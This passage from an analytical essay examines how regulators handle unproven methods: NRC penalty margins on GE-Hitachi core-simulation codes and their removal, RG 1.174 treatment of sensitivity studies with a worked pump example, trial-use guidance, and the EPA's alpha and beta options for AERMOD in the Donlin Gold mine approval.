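Cofrentes ran at about 104 percent of its original power in cycle 13 and 112 percent in cycle 15, short of the 120 percent that an American owner could request. But the staff looked at power per litre of core, which in cycle 15 was 58.6 kilowatts, close to the highest in the company's database. Later figures from GE-Hitachi support this choice, since the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania produce almost the same power per litre, 58.4 kilowatts, at 120 percent of their original power. The percentage is a poor guide to conditions inside the core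 because it depends on how cautiously the designers chose the original power.

The technicians measured each bundle from its four corners at 25 heights. Rods that stop partway up change how many gamma rays reach the detector. GE-Hitachi calculated a correction for this with MCNP, a detailed code from the same family as the MCNP6 used in the CMS5 review. The measured powers were therefore partly calculated, though with a different code from the ones under test.

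GE-Hitachi left out three sets of data:

- Some of the scanned bundles belonged to groups in which technicians had not scanned all four. To use these groups, the company would have had to fill the gaps with calculated values, and would then have been comparing the code partly with a calculation. It still counted the bundles in its overall error statistics.
- Four measurements from cycle 15 were wrong because a component that absorbs gamma rays was missing from the equipment.
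- Several bundles at the edge of the core produced little power. The codes predict power less well there because it changes steeply from one side of a bundle to the other.

It's usually a bad idea to leave out cases because a code handles them poorly, but there was a better reason to leave out edge bundles, which produce too little power to come near the safety limit. The NRC staff also checked the cycle 15 result with an excluded edge bundle put back in and still found it consistent with the earlier estimate.

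Eight complete groups of four remained from each cycle. As with CMS5, most of the error values are blank in the public evaluation, so outsiders can't check the arithmetic. In cycle 13 the error was slightly larger than the value assumed in the safety limit calculation. The staff thought eight groups were too few to conclude that the error had really grown.

They were right that eight groups is a small sample, but a small sample also makes it hard to rule out an increase. If each group provides three independent comparisons (the fourth bundle's share is whatever remains), eight groups provide 24. If the errors also follow a bell curve, which GE-Hitachi's own test supported, the true spread could plausibly be as much as 39 percent larger than the measured one. With sixteen groups, it could still be about 25 percent larger.

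GE-Hitachi also combined the eight groups with 50 older ones from Hatch, which gave a slightly smaller error than before. But the old groups so outnumber the new ones that even a much larger error in the new groups would barely raise the combined figure. Suppose that the typical error was 2 percent in the 50 old groups and 3 percent in the 8 new ones. The combined error would be the square root of (50 × 2² + 8 × 3²) ÷ 58, or about 2.2 percent. The NRC staff did not regard the combined figure as sufficient on its own. The cycle 15 data were more useful. The average error from the two Cofrentes campaigns alone agreed well with the estimate from Hatch.

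The staff also looked for trends, such as the growing error in the heated-rod example, and found none with bundle power or burnup. They wanted to check for a trend with steam too, but nobody had measured it, so they used height in the bundle instead, because the share of steam increases towards the top. They found no trend with height either.

The safety limit calculation also had some hidden conservatism because it still used the error estimate for TGBLA04 and PANAC10, the less accurate predecessors of the codes under review. The new codes only had to perform as well as the old ones at the new conditions.

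To decide whether Cofrentes resembled an uprated American plant, the staff compared it with the plants in the original review on four quantities: the highest bundle power, the highest ratio of power to flow in a bundle, the steam fraction at the top, and the highest heat output per unit length of rod. The ranges were consistent, and the staff approved a reduction of 0.01 in both conditions.

### Two bundles at FitzPatrick

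There was less evidence on pin power. It came from two bundles at FitzPatrick, a 560-bundle reactor in New York State that was running at about 104 percent of its original power. One had been in the core for one cycle and the other for two. Technicians scanned individual rods along the diagonal of each bundle, and some in mirror-image positions. They also scanned a reference rod repeatedly to find out how much of the scatter came from the measurement itself.

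The NRC staff set a stricter test than the company had proposed. They left out part of the uncertainty that the safety limit calculation allows for pin power, and compared the measured errors with the remainder. The errors were still within it and showed no trend along the height of the bundles. The results for the two bundles were very similar, which suggests that burnup made little difference. But two bundles from one reactor provide very little information about how the error varies between reactors.

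The staff asked about an apparent pattern in the errors. GE-Hitachi replied that a more detailed calculation would improve the comparison. It had left that calculation out of its statistics because the normal design process doesn't use it, and the result would not represent the method plant owners rely on. The staff agreed. An approval applies to a method as people use it, so this was the right comparison even though it made the codes look worse.

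FitzPatrick was less like an uprated plant than Cofrentes was. Its core produced 51.2 kilowatts per litre, near the bottom of the company's database. The hottest bundles at the uprated plants reached 7.5 megawatts, more than either scanned bundle, and contained somewhat more steam. The staff therefore called the FitzPatrick data "representative" of extended power uprates, meaning reasonably similar, but not "bounding", which would require conditions at least as severe as any the method will be used for.

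The staff argued that the data were representative because the two bundles had run at high power for most of their time in the core. From a graph, they judged that one bundle's average power over the cycle was well above 5.5 megawatts, the typical average in an uprated core. Exceeding that average is a rather weak test, because the safety limit mainly concerns the hottest bundles. The staff removed another 0.01 from both conditions. The lack of any trend and the use of the old error estimates make that decision easier to defend.

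The staff also asked what would happen if an owner moved beyond the data in two directions at once, with a longer interval between calibrations of the fixed detectors in the core and a higher ratio of power to flow. This combination resembles the empty corner in the ranges of the boiling formulas. GE-Hitachi calculated an upper bound for the combined error in rod heat output, and the staff accepted it because it was still within the allowance.

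### The decision of March 2012

Together, the two reductions removed the entire added margin for extended power uprates. For MELLLA+, the NRC kept a margin of 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the ratio of the reactor's power (in megawatts) to its water flow (in millions of pounds per hour). The table shows the effect on the invented plant, whose operating limit is 1.34 without any added margin.

| Operation | Margin from January 2008 | Operating limit | Margin from March 2012 | Operating limit |
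|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended power uprate | 0.02 | 1.36 | None | 1.34 |
| MELLLA+, power-to-flow ratio up to 42 | 0.03 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 1.35 |
| MELLLA+, power-to-flow ratio above 42 | 0.03 | 1.37 | 0.02 | 1.36 |

GE-Hitachi had asked the NRC to remove both conditions completely. The staff refused for MELLLA+ because neither FitzPatrick nor Cofrentes had operated in that range. The FitzPatrick data showed no trend up to a steam fraction of about 75 percent, but MELLLA+ goes above 90. Cofrentes had run at high power over a range of flows, which made its data more relevant, but its flow never went as low as American owners were proposing. The scans also stopped at a power-to-flow ratio of 42, and the staff were unwilling to extrapolate beyond that without more margin.

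That threshold is close to normal operation. Peach Bottom's reactors each produce 3,951 megawatts with a rated flow of 102.5 million pounds per hour, a ratio of 38.5. At full power, the ratio exceeds 42 once the flow drops below about 92 percent of its rated value. Some plants planned to operate at much higher ratios. When the NRC reviewed an application to use MELLLA+ at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it asked about an operating point with a ratio of 57.42.

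The staff were also concerned that, with so much steam and such fast neutrons, some of the codes' modelling assumptions might no longer hold. An error of this kind would affect the whole calculation, so the travelling probes should reveal it once a plant was running under MELLLA+. The NRC therefore stated in its decision that it could remove the remaining margin if GE-Hitachi submitted operating data, but it did not specify how small the errors had to be.

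GE-Hitachi's *Applicability of GE Methods to Expanded Operating Domains* (2012) reproduces the NRC's approval letter. According to the letter, the NRC slightly changed Sections 3.3 and 4.0 of its evaluation after recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, and further review by its own staff. The letter doesn't describe the changes. However, the evaluation's sections on Cofrentes and FitzPatrick each take 0.01 off Limitation 5, which would leave 0.01 for all MELLLA+ operation, and the 0.02 for ratios above 42 appears only in the two sections that changed. The committee therefore probably prompted the split at 42 and the resulting extra 0.01 at high ratios.

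The NRC attached its decision to the original evaluation as Appendix I. It replaced the text of Limitation 4 with "This Limitation has been removed according to Appendix I of this SE [safety evaluation]" and added a similar note to Limitation 5, along with the new wording. These notes are clearer than the asterisks in the CMS5 evaluation, some of which lead to no explanation, because readers can look up why Limitation 4 was removed. The other conditions kept their numbers, so older plant documents still cite them correctly.

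The process took more than five years from promise to decision. GE-Hitachi submitted its data in August 2009, 33 months after the promise, although according to the title of the FitzPatrick report, those scans were made in October 2006, a month before the promise. The NRC then took 31 months to decide, and GE-Hitachi sent its main set of answers to the staff's questions about halfway through that review, in December 2010. Owners who used the codes for an uprated plant had to apply the extra 0.02 throughout, even though the data later used to remove it already existed.

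### What happened to the remaining margin

On 15 September 2017, GE-Hitachi asked the NRC to remove the rest of the margin. By then the NRC had licensed five reactors for MELLLA+, and the codes had been compared with probe readings at four of them: Monticello, both Peach Bottom reactors and Nine Mile Point Unit 2. All four were running at 120 percent of their original power.

Errors differ between plants and between cycles for many reasons, such as a failed probe or a badly calibrated flow meter, and these differences could hide the effect of a higher power-to-flow ratio. In the tests, operators therefore took several readings in quick succession and changed only what was needed to vary the ratio. GE-Hitachi reported no unfavourable trend in the errors with the ratio or with the amount of steam, at ratios below or above 42.

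These data cover conditions that the gamma scans missed, but in less detail. A probe reading tests the power of a group of four bundles and can't directly test how the code divides that power among the bundles or their rods. The NRC had accepted in 2012 that the failure it was concerned about would appear in probe readings, so the readings were relevant to its remaining doubt. They were weaker evidence about the 0.01 that covered bundle and pin errors at the highest ratios.

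The fuel had also changed again, and Peach Bottom was running entirely on GNF2, a different design from the fuel in the scans. The NRC had dealt with this separately because its original approval was also limited by fuel type. Its *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for Supplement 3 covers GNF2, and its *Final Safety Evaluation for NEDC-33173P Supplement 5* (2019) covers GNF2's successor, GNF3.

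Grand Gulf, the fifth reactor, had no test data in 2017. The title of the NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station Submittal of Supplemental Information for NEDC-33173P Supplement 6* (2019) shows that the plant supplied more information to support the request before a decision.

The NRC almost certainly lifted the remaining margin by August 2019, more than eleven years after it first imposed the conditions. GE-Hitachi's *Fulfillment of Limitation & Condition 23 for NEDC-33173P* (2020) cites an August 2019 "-A" version of the supplement on removing the penalty, and a supplement gets this suffix only after the NRC approves it. The NRC's *Incorporation of Supplements 5 and 6 into NEDC-33173P-A, Revision 5* (2019) also lists the supplement as part of the accepted report. These titles don't show whether the NRC attached new terms.

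A separate condition, Limitation 23, required the company to submit data from the first plant to use MELLLA+, including probe comparisons and measures of how well the codes predicted the chain reaction. The NRC had said in 2012 that it would reconsider the margin when it reviewed these data. In practice, GE-Hitachi presented results at annual meetings and made a separate request about the margin. It submitted its final report on Limitation 23, with data from all five reactors, in May 2020, after the supplement on the margin had received its "-A" designation. GE-Hitachi concluded that the codes performed as expected and that it had no more reporting to do.

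### Added margin as a regulatory tool

An added margin lets people use a method before all the evidence is available. It's also easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the owner added 0.02. The NRC also divided the margin by cause, so the staff could remove each part when the relevant evidence was good enough. The Cofrentes scans addressed the 0.01 for bundle power, and the FitzPatrick scans addressed the 0.01 for pin power. With a single margin of 0.03, the staff would have had to argue about how much of it each set of measurements justified removing.

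The size of the margin is harder to defend. The 2012 evaluation explains what each 0.01 was for but gives no calculation to support that figure. A fixed margin also works best against errors that grow gradually. If the codes had failed at high steam fractions, as the staff feared they might, there was no reason to expect the error to stay within 0.03. The requirement to keep comparing the codes with operating plants was probably better protection against such a failure.

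In hindsight, the margin for extended power uprates may have been unnecessary, since the measured errors were within the old allowances. But the staff didn't have those measurements in 2008, and we can't tell from a single case whether such margins are usually too large. In other cases, new data may have shown a larger error than the margin covered.

The dates don't establish that the penalty made General Electric collect the data. The company had promised the measurements more than a year before the final evaluation, and it had scanned the FitzPatrick bundles even earlier. It may have expected a penalty, or it may have needed the data anyway to sell modern fuel. The penalty does seem to have made the company ask for relief sooner, since its request came less than a month after the corrected evaluation.

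This case also can't show how often regulators lift such conditions. It has a detailed public record because a large company had good data and customers who would benefit, and was willing to pursue the matter for more than a decade. If a vendor leaves the market or can't afford new tests, a temporary margin could stay in place indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

Regulators in other fields use similar tools. Bank supervisors, for example, require extra capital from a bank whose model they doubt. But an added margin makes sense only if the regulator has some idea of how wrong the method could be, and in which direction. The NRC staff had decades of gamma scans and were asking whether a known error had grown. For a method with no such history, any margin they chose would have been little more than a guess.

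## Methods allowed for sensitivity studies but not for the final decision

If a regulator can't tell how large a method's errors might be, it can still let people use the method as a secondary check, while basing its decision on another method's result.

Much of the NRC's guidance on sensitivity studies concerns probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with events that could upset a plant, such as a pipe break or the loss of outside electricity. They list the equipment failures and human errors that could turn each event into an accident, estimate how often each combination would occur, and add up the frequencies. The main total is the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core. Another total, the large early release frequency, counts only accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could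 evacuate.

These assessments also need computer codes. For each event, analysts have to know how much equipment is enough, for instance whether keeping the core cool takes one pump or two. They usually work this out with a code that models the flow of water and heat.

### How the NRC judges an increase in risk

Plant owners often want to change something that slightly increases risk, such as testing a valve less often. The main guidance on these requests is the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, which the NRC issued in January 2018. It sorts changes by the size of the increase, per reactor per year:

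| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 for core damage, or 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
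| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

A request has to satisfy both sets of figures. The guide calls the lines between the rows "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are too rough to support a strict cut-off. The closer a result is to a line, the more detail the NRC expects and the more carefully it reviews the result. The staff never decide on the risk figure alone. They also consider safety margins, the plant's other layers of protection, and how the owner will monitor the change.

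Some NRC programmes let owners approve their own changes, and the limits in those programmes are firmer. An owner whose figure exceeds the limit can't treat the guideline as met, but may send the case to the NRC with more information.

### Where a second calculation comes in

RG 1.174 describes three kinds of uncertainty, including parameter uncertainty and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers such as the failure rate of a pump. Analysts give each number a probability distribution, carry the distributions through the calculation, and compare the mean of the result with the guidelines. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the assessment leaves out, such as some external hazards or the effects of bad management.

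Model uncertainty, or doubt about which model is right, is the kind of uncertainty that matters most for a trial method. Analysts can deal with it by giving each model a weight and including all their results in the mean, as they often do for earthquakes. But a different model of water flow may change how many pumps the plant needs, which changes the whole structure of the assessment. In those cases, analysts usually pick one model and run the others, if at all, as sensitivity studies.

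The guide asks owners to show that reasonable alternative models would not significantly change the assessment. In particular, they should identify the alternatives that would push the result towards unacceptability, and either run them or explain why they don't apply. In general the result should stay in the same row of the table. If it doesn't, owners can use the study to decide where to add compensating measures or closer monitoring, or they can redesign the change so that it doesn't involve the doubtful part of the model. A sensitivity study can therefore affect what happens at the plant even if the figure used for the decision stays the same.

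*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), also known as NUREG-1855, turns this advice into a procedure with seven stages. In the stage on model uncertainty, analysts list the doubtful models and assumptions and discard those irrelevant to the request. For the rest, they note which part of the assessment is affected and whether the model is conservative. They then test which ones are "key", meaning they could influence the decision. The next stage covers the owner's options, which include changing the request and refining the analysis, and the last covers the NRC's review. The agency may soon add to this advice. In August 2026 it asked for comments on draft instructions for its reviewers, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026).

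### An example with two codes

Suppose an owner wants to test two backup pumps half as often. A fault could then go unnoticed for twice as long, so the chance that a given pump fails when needed rises from 1 to 2 percent. The plant needs these pumps about once in 500 years, and the pumps fail independently of each other. (All the plant figures here are invented.)

According to the approved code, one pump is always enough, so the core is damaged only if both fail. The chance of that rises from 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, to 0.02², or 4 in 10,000. Dividing the difference, 0.0003, by 500 years gives an increase of 6 in 10 million per year, which puts the request in the first row of the table.

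A trial code gives the same result in 94 percent of these events, but in the other 6 percent it calculates that the plant needs both pumps. In those events a single failure is enough to damage the core, and the chance of at least one failure rises from 0.0199 to 0.0396, an increase of 0.0197. With the trial code, the increase in core damage frequency is therefore (0.94 × 0.0003 + 0.06 × 0.0197) ÷ 500, or about 3 in a million per year. This is about five times the other code's estimate, although the codes' results differ in only 6 percent of the events.

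The trial result moves the request to the second row, so the owner now has to establish the plant's total core damage frequency, a step it could otherwise have skipped. The NRC can still consider the request if that total is 4 in 100,000, but if it is 2 in 10,000, the request would not qualify on the trial code's figure.

In the reverse case, the approved code shows that some events need both pumps and gives 3 in a million, while the trial code gives 6 in 10 million. The owner still has to show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, despite the trial code's lower figure.

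Both versions lead to the same requirement, because each bases it on the higher figure. If a conclusion must hold under the original model and every reasonable alternative, it must hold under the least favourable of them.

Weighting the two codes would have a similar effect. With one-sixth of the weight on the higher figure, the mean is (1/6 × 3) + (5/6 × 0.6), which is exactly 1 in a million. A trial code therefore needs only a little more than one-sixth of the weight to move the request into the second row if it gives the higher figure, but more than five-sixths to move it back into the first if it gives the lower one. This happens because large numbers dominate an average, even if no one is prejudiced against trial codes. But RG 1.174 acknowledges that such weights are subjective, and an owner could keep the request in the first row by giving an unwelcome higher figure only 10 percent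 of the weight.

### How far the documents support the asymmetry

In its simple version, the rule allows a trial method to be used to raise a doubt but not to remove one. RG 1.174 only partly supports this rule.

On the unfavourable side, the owner only has to deal with *reasonable* alternatives. The guide takes its definition from an engineering standard, which requires that the technical community broadly accept the alternative and that its technical basis be at least as sound as that of the model in use. Many trial codes would not meet this definition, and an owner could then leave the code out and explain why, even if the result was alarming. If a trial code did meet it, its basis would be at least as sound as the approved code's, which makes it harder to explain why its results couldn't also be used to justify a pass.

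The guide lets an owner whose figure is in the second row argue that the request should be treated as if it were in the first, for example because the analysis was too pessimistic about some contributors. The trial code's lower figure could support that argument, but it couldn't replace the approved figure.

The remaining difference is in the burden of proof. Owners must respond to credible evidence that the risk is higher than they calculated, but the NRC may choose whether to accept evidence that it is lower.

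The guide more clearly treats high and low results differently when they come from studies that cover only some hazards, such as the individual plant examinations owners did for the NRC. An owner whose change adds less than 1 in a million to the plant's core damage frequency doesn't have to calculate the total. But if a partial study already gives a figure well above 1 in 10,000, the owner may have to explain why it shouldn't be reducing the risk instead. A low figure from the same study is much weaker evidence, because the omitted hazards might add a lot of risk.

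This reasoning is sound because the direction of the error is known. Leaving out a hazard can only make the total too low, so a partial total that exceeds the limit will still exceed it when the analysts add the rest (unless they overestimated the hazards they included). With a trial code, we usually don't know the direction of the error. It is still reasonable to be stricter about its favourable results, because wrongly accepting a dangerous change does more harm than wrongly questioning a harmless one, but this doesn't make the code's unfavourable results any more reliable.

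### Sensitivity analyses and sensitivity studies

The NRC's guidance on cracks in metal distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. Analysts use probabilistic fracture mechanics to estimate the chance that a crack will grow until a pipe or vessel breaks. They draw values for uncertain inputs, such as crack depth and steel toughness, and repeat the calculation many times.

The guide in force is the first edition of the NRC's *Preparing Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Submittals* (2022), also known as RG 1.245. The NRC published a draft revision in July 2025 but abandoned it in June 2026 because it didn't provide the clarity the staff wanted. The draft changed two sections, on the regulatory context and on the information that applicants make available. The definitions and tables described here come from the draft, but they were probably the same in the 2022 guide.

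In the draft's terms, a *sensitivity analysis* measures how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each uncertain input. It might show, for example, that 70 percent of the variation in the result comes from the depth of the crack. A *sensitivity study* repeats the calculation under "credible alternative assumptions". It might show that the chance of a break triples when analysts replace one formula for crack growth with another.

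Only a sensitivity study can show that the conclusion depends on the choice of formula. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts take the model as given, so they could rank every input's influence correctly within a model that is badly wrong. Hund, Lewis and colleagues put the two in separate steps in *Guidance on Performing and Documenting Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Analyses*, a draft of the guide's companion report. Analysts do the sensitivity analysis while estimating the result and its uncertainty, then use sensitivity studies to assess whether the modelling assumptions are credible.

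The difference affects which methods an owner can use. Fracture calculations can be slow, so analysts sometimes replace the full model with a surrogate, a quick formula fitted to the full model's results. Under the draft, owners should describe and validate any surrogate. If they use it only for a sensitivity analysis, they must also describe the features of the different surrogates. But if they use it to work out the uncertainty in the final result, they must quantify the surrogate's error and add it to that uncertainty. A surrogate that is 10 percent out may still show correctly that crack depth matters more than toughness, but an error of that size could change whether the final result meets the limit.

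This is close to an official sensitivity-only grade, because the same formula has to meet a lower standard when its result doesn't determine the final decision. But it concerns sensitivity analysis, not sensitivity studies, and an owner who quantifies the error can still use the surrogate for the decision.

The draft takes almost the opposite approach to new models, making sensitivity studies a condition for using them in the decision. An owner may put a first-of-a-kind model, one not yet published in a peer-reviewed journal, into the main calculation, but must run sensitivity studies on it and compare its trends with expected behaviour and with the data behind it.

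How much sensitivity analysis the owner has to do depends on the code's history and on how close the result is to the acceptance criterion. An approved code needs no new sensitivity studies if the owner uses it within its validated range, with the same inputs and for the same kind of result. Outside that range the owner has to do some, and for a custom code with many variables the owner has to study both the model and the inputs. If the result is less than ten times better than the acceptance criterion and the owner has no strong basis for some inputs, the owner has to run sensitivity studies on those inputs.

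### Methods and data that the NRC accepted only as support

NRC staff limit the role of a method or data set case by case, and their reasons vary. None of these guides has a formal "sensitivity only" class.

RG 1.174 itself restricts one method. Some plant owners have an assessment that covers damage to the core but not the release that might follow. They can estimate large early releases with simplified event trees, diagrams that branch according to what works and what fails after the core is damaged. But they may use this method only when the plant is not close to the guidelines for core damage or large early releases. In that case it can supply the deciding figure; otherwise the owner needs a better method. The rule is sensible, but it is harder to check than the heated-rod example because the passage doesn't define "close".

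In the 2026 CMS5 review, NRC staff restricted a data set in this way. They accepted the measurements in the conference paper on high-burnup fuel only as support and relied mainly on CASMO5's agreement with another code, because they knew more about how the calculation had been done than about how the measurements had been made.

A supporting role doesn't always reflect doubt about a method. In the General Electric case, GE-Hitachi kept one calculation out of its FitzPatrick error statistics. That calculation was more accurate than the method under review, but plant owners don't use it.

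Like the other conditions described so far, the restriction in all three cases applies to a use of the method, not to the method itself. Without a formal class, staff can tailor each restriction to the reason for it. But later applicants have no list of the methods and papers that the NRC has accepted only as support, so each restriction can only be found by reading the evaluation.

### Whether reviewers should see results they can't rely on

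One objection to sensitivity-only use is that a number can influence reviewers even if they aren't allowed to base the decision on it. In the second version of the pump example, the approved code gives 3 in a million and the trial code gives 6 in 10 million. The boundaries in RG 1.174 are approximate, so the reviewer has to decide how much further analysis to demand. The lower figure may lead the reviewer to demand less, while the written decision would cite other reasons. The owner also chooses which studies to submit, so it could run five trial codes and report only the most favorable result.

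However, keeping the result out would hide a relevant doubt. In the first version of the example, the trial code provides the only sign that one pump may not always be enough. If the regulator refused to look at the result, the owner would know about a disagreement that the regulator had not seen.

I think the reply is more convincing for unfavourable results, while the objection has more force for favourable ones. RG 1.174 roughly follows this division, since it tells owners to look for alternatives that make the results worse but doesn't ask them to look for ones that make them better. The drawback is that an owner who expects a trial code to give unfavourable results has a reason not to run it, much as a company in Studsvik's position might decide not to look for data that disagree with its code.

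The draft guidance on fracture mechanics has a partial remedy. When owners have modified a code with many variables, or used it outside its validated range, the guidance asks them to list the uncertain assumptions they considered for sensitivity studies, explain why they tested some and not others, and state the question each study was meant to answer. This makes selective reporting harder, and it would be harder still if owners had to file the list before running the calculations. Reviewers could also record their conclusion from the approved method before seeing the trial result. RG 1.174's advice on sensitivity studies includes neither precaution. These guides contain no evidence on how much favourable results sway reviewers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

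### Trial use of the guidance itself

The NRC also issues its own guidance for trial use. The best-documented case is *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004), the trial version of RG 1.200. RG 1.200 helps owners show that a risk assessment is good enough to support a decision, and RG 1.174 relies on it for that purpose.

The NRC published a draft of the guide in November 2002, and the public comments were positive. But some technical issues remained, and the staff thought it best to resolve them by testing the guide on real applications. In February 2004 they issued it for pilot applications, with a warning that it "does not establish any final staff positions".

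The warning had a legal purpose. The NRC's Backfit Rule limits the agency's power to impose new or changed requirements on existing plants. The trial guide stated that changes made before its final adoption would not count as backfits, so the staff could tighten it after the pilots without justifying the changes under that rule.

Unlike a method restricted to sensitivity studies, the guide affected real decisions from the start. Owners in the pilots could use it to support real requests, and were promised a lighter review in return. Reviewers would not need to examine the whole risk assessment in depth, and could concentrate on its key assumptions and on concerns that outside experts had raised. The guide was a trial in the sense that the NRC could easily change it afterwards.

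RG 1.200 moved beyond trial use and had reached its third revision by December 2020, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (2020). RG 1.247, a newer guide that does a similar job for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, has taken longer. The NRC issued it in March 2022 for a two-year trial and made no changes in response to the first round of comments. The trial ended in May 2024 without a final version. In August 2026 the NRC issued the guide for trial again with minimal changes, as *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026).

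The NRC gave almost the same reason as in 2004, that some technical issues are best resolved by testing the guide on actual applications. Comments are open until 19 October 2026, and a three-year trial will follow, which the agency may extend. On that schedule, the second trial will end in late 2029, more than seven years after the first one began. The staff can learn only from applications that companies submit, so a fixed-length trial may end before they have enough experience to judge the guide. The agency could instead end the trial after a set number of completed reviews, but the guide might then stay on trial indefinitely if few companies applied.

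## Air quality models: experimental, trial and regulatory options

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also lets people try new methods before it fully approves them. It builds trial versions into its approved software as options that users can switch on, and labels each with its status. To make an option part of the standard method, the agency has to change a federal regulation, which involves a published proposal, a public hearing and a comment period.

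AERMOD is software that predicts how gases, smoke and dust spread within about 50 kilometres of their source. A company that wants to build a large power station or mine uses it to show that the surrounding air would still meet national standards. State agencies also use it in their plans for meeting the standards, and transport planners use it to estimate pollution from roads.

AERMOD treats pollution as a plume that drifts downwind and spreads out. A companion program, AERMET, converts weather records into hourly estimates of quantities such as turbulence. More turbulence usually widens the plume and lowers the concentration at its centre, so if AERMET underestimates turbulence, AERMOD will overestimate the concentrations from a source near the ground.

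### Preferred, alternative and screening models

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to specify "with reasonable particularity" which models applicants should use for certain construction permits. The agency does this in a guideline that it first published in 1978, now Appendix W to Part 51 of its regulations. The latest revision is EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024).

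Applicants can use a *preferred* model without defending the choice. There are only three, and AERMOD is the one for most sources on land. An *alternative* model is any other model an applicant wants to use instead, and it needs case-by-case approval. A *screening* technique usually gives a deliberately high estimate, so a source that passes doesn't need a more detailed study. Partial risk assessments at nuclear plants, by contrast, tend to give low estimates.

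A model can also move down a class. In 2003 the EPA made CALPUFF its preferred model for distances beyond 50 kilometres, and in 2017 it reduced CALPUFF to a screening technique.

### Alpha and beta options

Since 2018, the EPA has divided AERMOD's unapproved options into alpha and beta. The table gives the definitions from the 2024 rule.

| Status | Evidence | Who decides | Use in a permit application |
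|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The idea seems to have merit but needs more testing, evaluation or peer review | The EPA, without a rule | None intended |
| Beta | The option suits the problem in theory, has passed peer review, and has improved predictions on adequate data without "inappropriate model biases" | The EPA, without a rule | Only as an alternative model, with approval for the particular site |
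| Regulatory | The same, after a public hearing and comments | The EPA Administrator, by rule | Ordinary use, within any limits in the rule |

The definition of beta changed slightly during the rulemaking. The proposal, EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2023), required a beta option to show "unbiased, improved model performance". The final definition could allow an option that overpredicts, but it uses the word "inappropriate" without defining it. Neither version sets a number for how much predictions must improve.

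Users must type ALPHA or BETA into the AERMOD input file to run an alpha or beta option, so a reviewer can immediately see that the applicant has departed from the approved method. The NRC's conditions on CMS5, by contrast, are in a separate document that an analyst has to look up. People outside the EPA can also write alpha or beta options and submit them to the agency.

### Approval for one gold mine

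In 2015 Donlin Gold was planning an open-pit mine in southwestern Alaska that would process 59,000 short tons of ore a day. It expected the main concern to be dust released near the ground, much of it from haul roads. Such dust builds up most when the wind is light and the air is stable, with little vertical mixing. AERMOD tended to overestimate pollution in these conditions because AERMET underestimated the friction velocity, a measure of the turbulence wind creates as it drags across the ground.

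The EPA had added a correction, ADJ_U\*, as a beta option in December 2012. Its effect could be large. For one hour on 26 December 2005 in the mine's weather data, the standard method gave a friction velocity of 0.04 metres per second and a mixing layer 19 metres deep. The correction raised these to 0.12 metres per second and 100 metres. In the company's trial runs for haul roads, it lowered the highest hourly estimates from about 60 micrograms per cubic metre to less than 35.

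Section 3.2.2 of Appendix W, in the 2005 version then in force, gave an applicant three ways to justify an alternative model:

- show that its estimates are equivalent to those of the preferred model
- show, by a statistical comparison with measured air quality, that it performs better than the preferred model for the given application
- show that the preferred model is less appropriate for the case, or that there isn't one

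Donlin chose the statistical comparison, which also required the company, the state and the EPA to agree on how to do the evaluation. Donlin couldn't measure dust from a mine that hadn't been built, so it relied on four studies of other places. The EPA's regional office for Alaska summarized them in its review (EPA, 2015).

| Study | Source of pollution | Standard method | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
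| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Tracer gas released 1 metre above hilly ground | 2 to 30 times too high | Within a factor of 2 |
| Idaho Falls, Idaho | Tracer gas released 3 metres above flat ground | About 2 times too high | Within a factor of 2 |
| Lovett power station, New York | 145-metre chimney among hills | Already good | Slightly less overprediction |
| Cordero Rojo coal mine, Wyoming | Mostly haul roads on flat ground | No factor given | "Significant improvement" |

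The Wyoming mine was the most similar to Donlin's, but the published results came from an earlier version of the software. The regional office called EPA headquarters staff, who confirmed that the current version gave similar results. This check was much less strict than the NRC's requirement that developers test the same frozen version they submit.

The regional staff accepted the case on 20 October 2015. On 1 December, *Surface Friction Velocity (u\*) Non-Default/Beta Option in AERMET Version 15181* (Kelly, 2015) asked for concurrence from the Model Clearinghouse, a central EPA office that reviews such decisions so that the agency's ten regions apply the same standards.

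Nine days later the EPA clarified the procedure for all regions in a memorandum, *Clarification on the Approval Process for Regulatory Application of the AERMOD Modeling* (Wayland, 2015). It explained that a beta option has no "special status or implicit approval" just because it is included in AERMOD. Anyone who switches one on is using an alternative model, even if the EPA has already proposed to adopt the option. A region may approve its use only with the Clearinghouse's concurrence, and the decision goes into a public database.

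The Clearinghouse concurred on 10 February 2016. Bridgers (2016), in *Model Clearinghouse Review of the Use of the ADJ_U\* Beta Option*, gave particular weight to the Wyoming study, where the improvement was statistically significant. He accepted Donlin's trial runs as evidence that the correction was relevant to the mine, but not as a test of its accuracy. The approval required Donlin to leave out its on-site turbulence measurements, because the EPA suspected that combining them with the correction would make the estimates too low. It also barred Donlin from using any of the LOWWIND options, another set of changes for light winds.

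### A later case and the value of precedent

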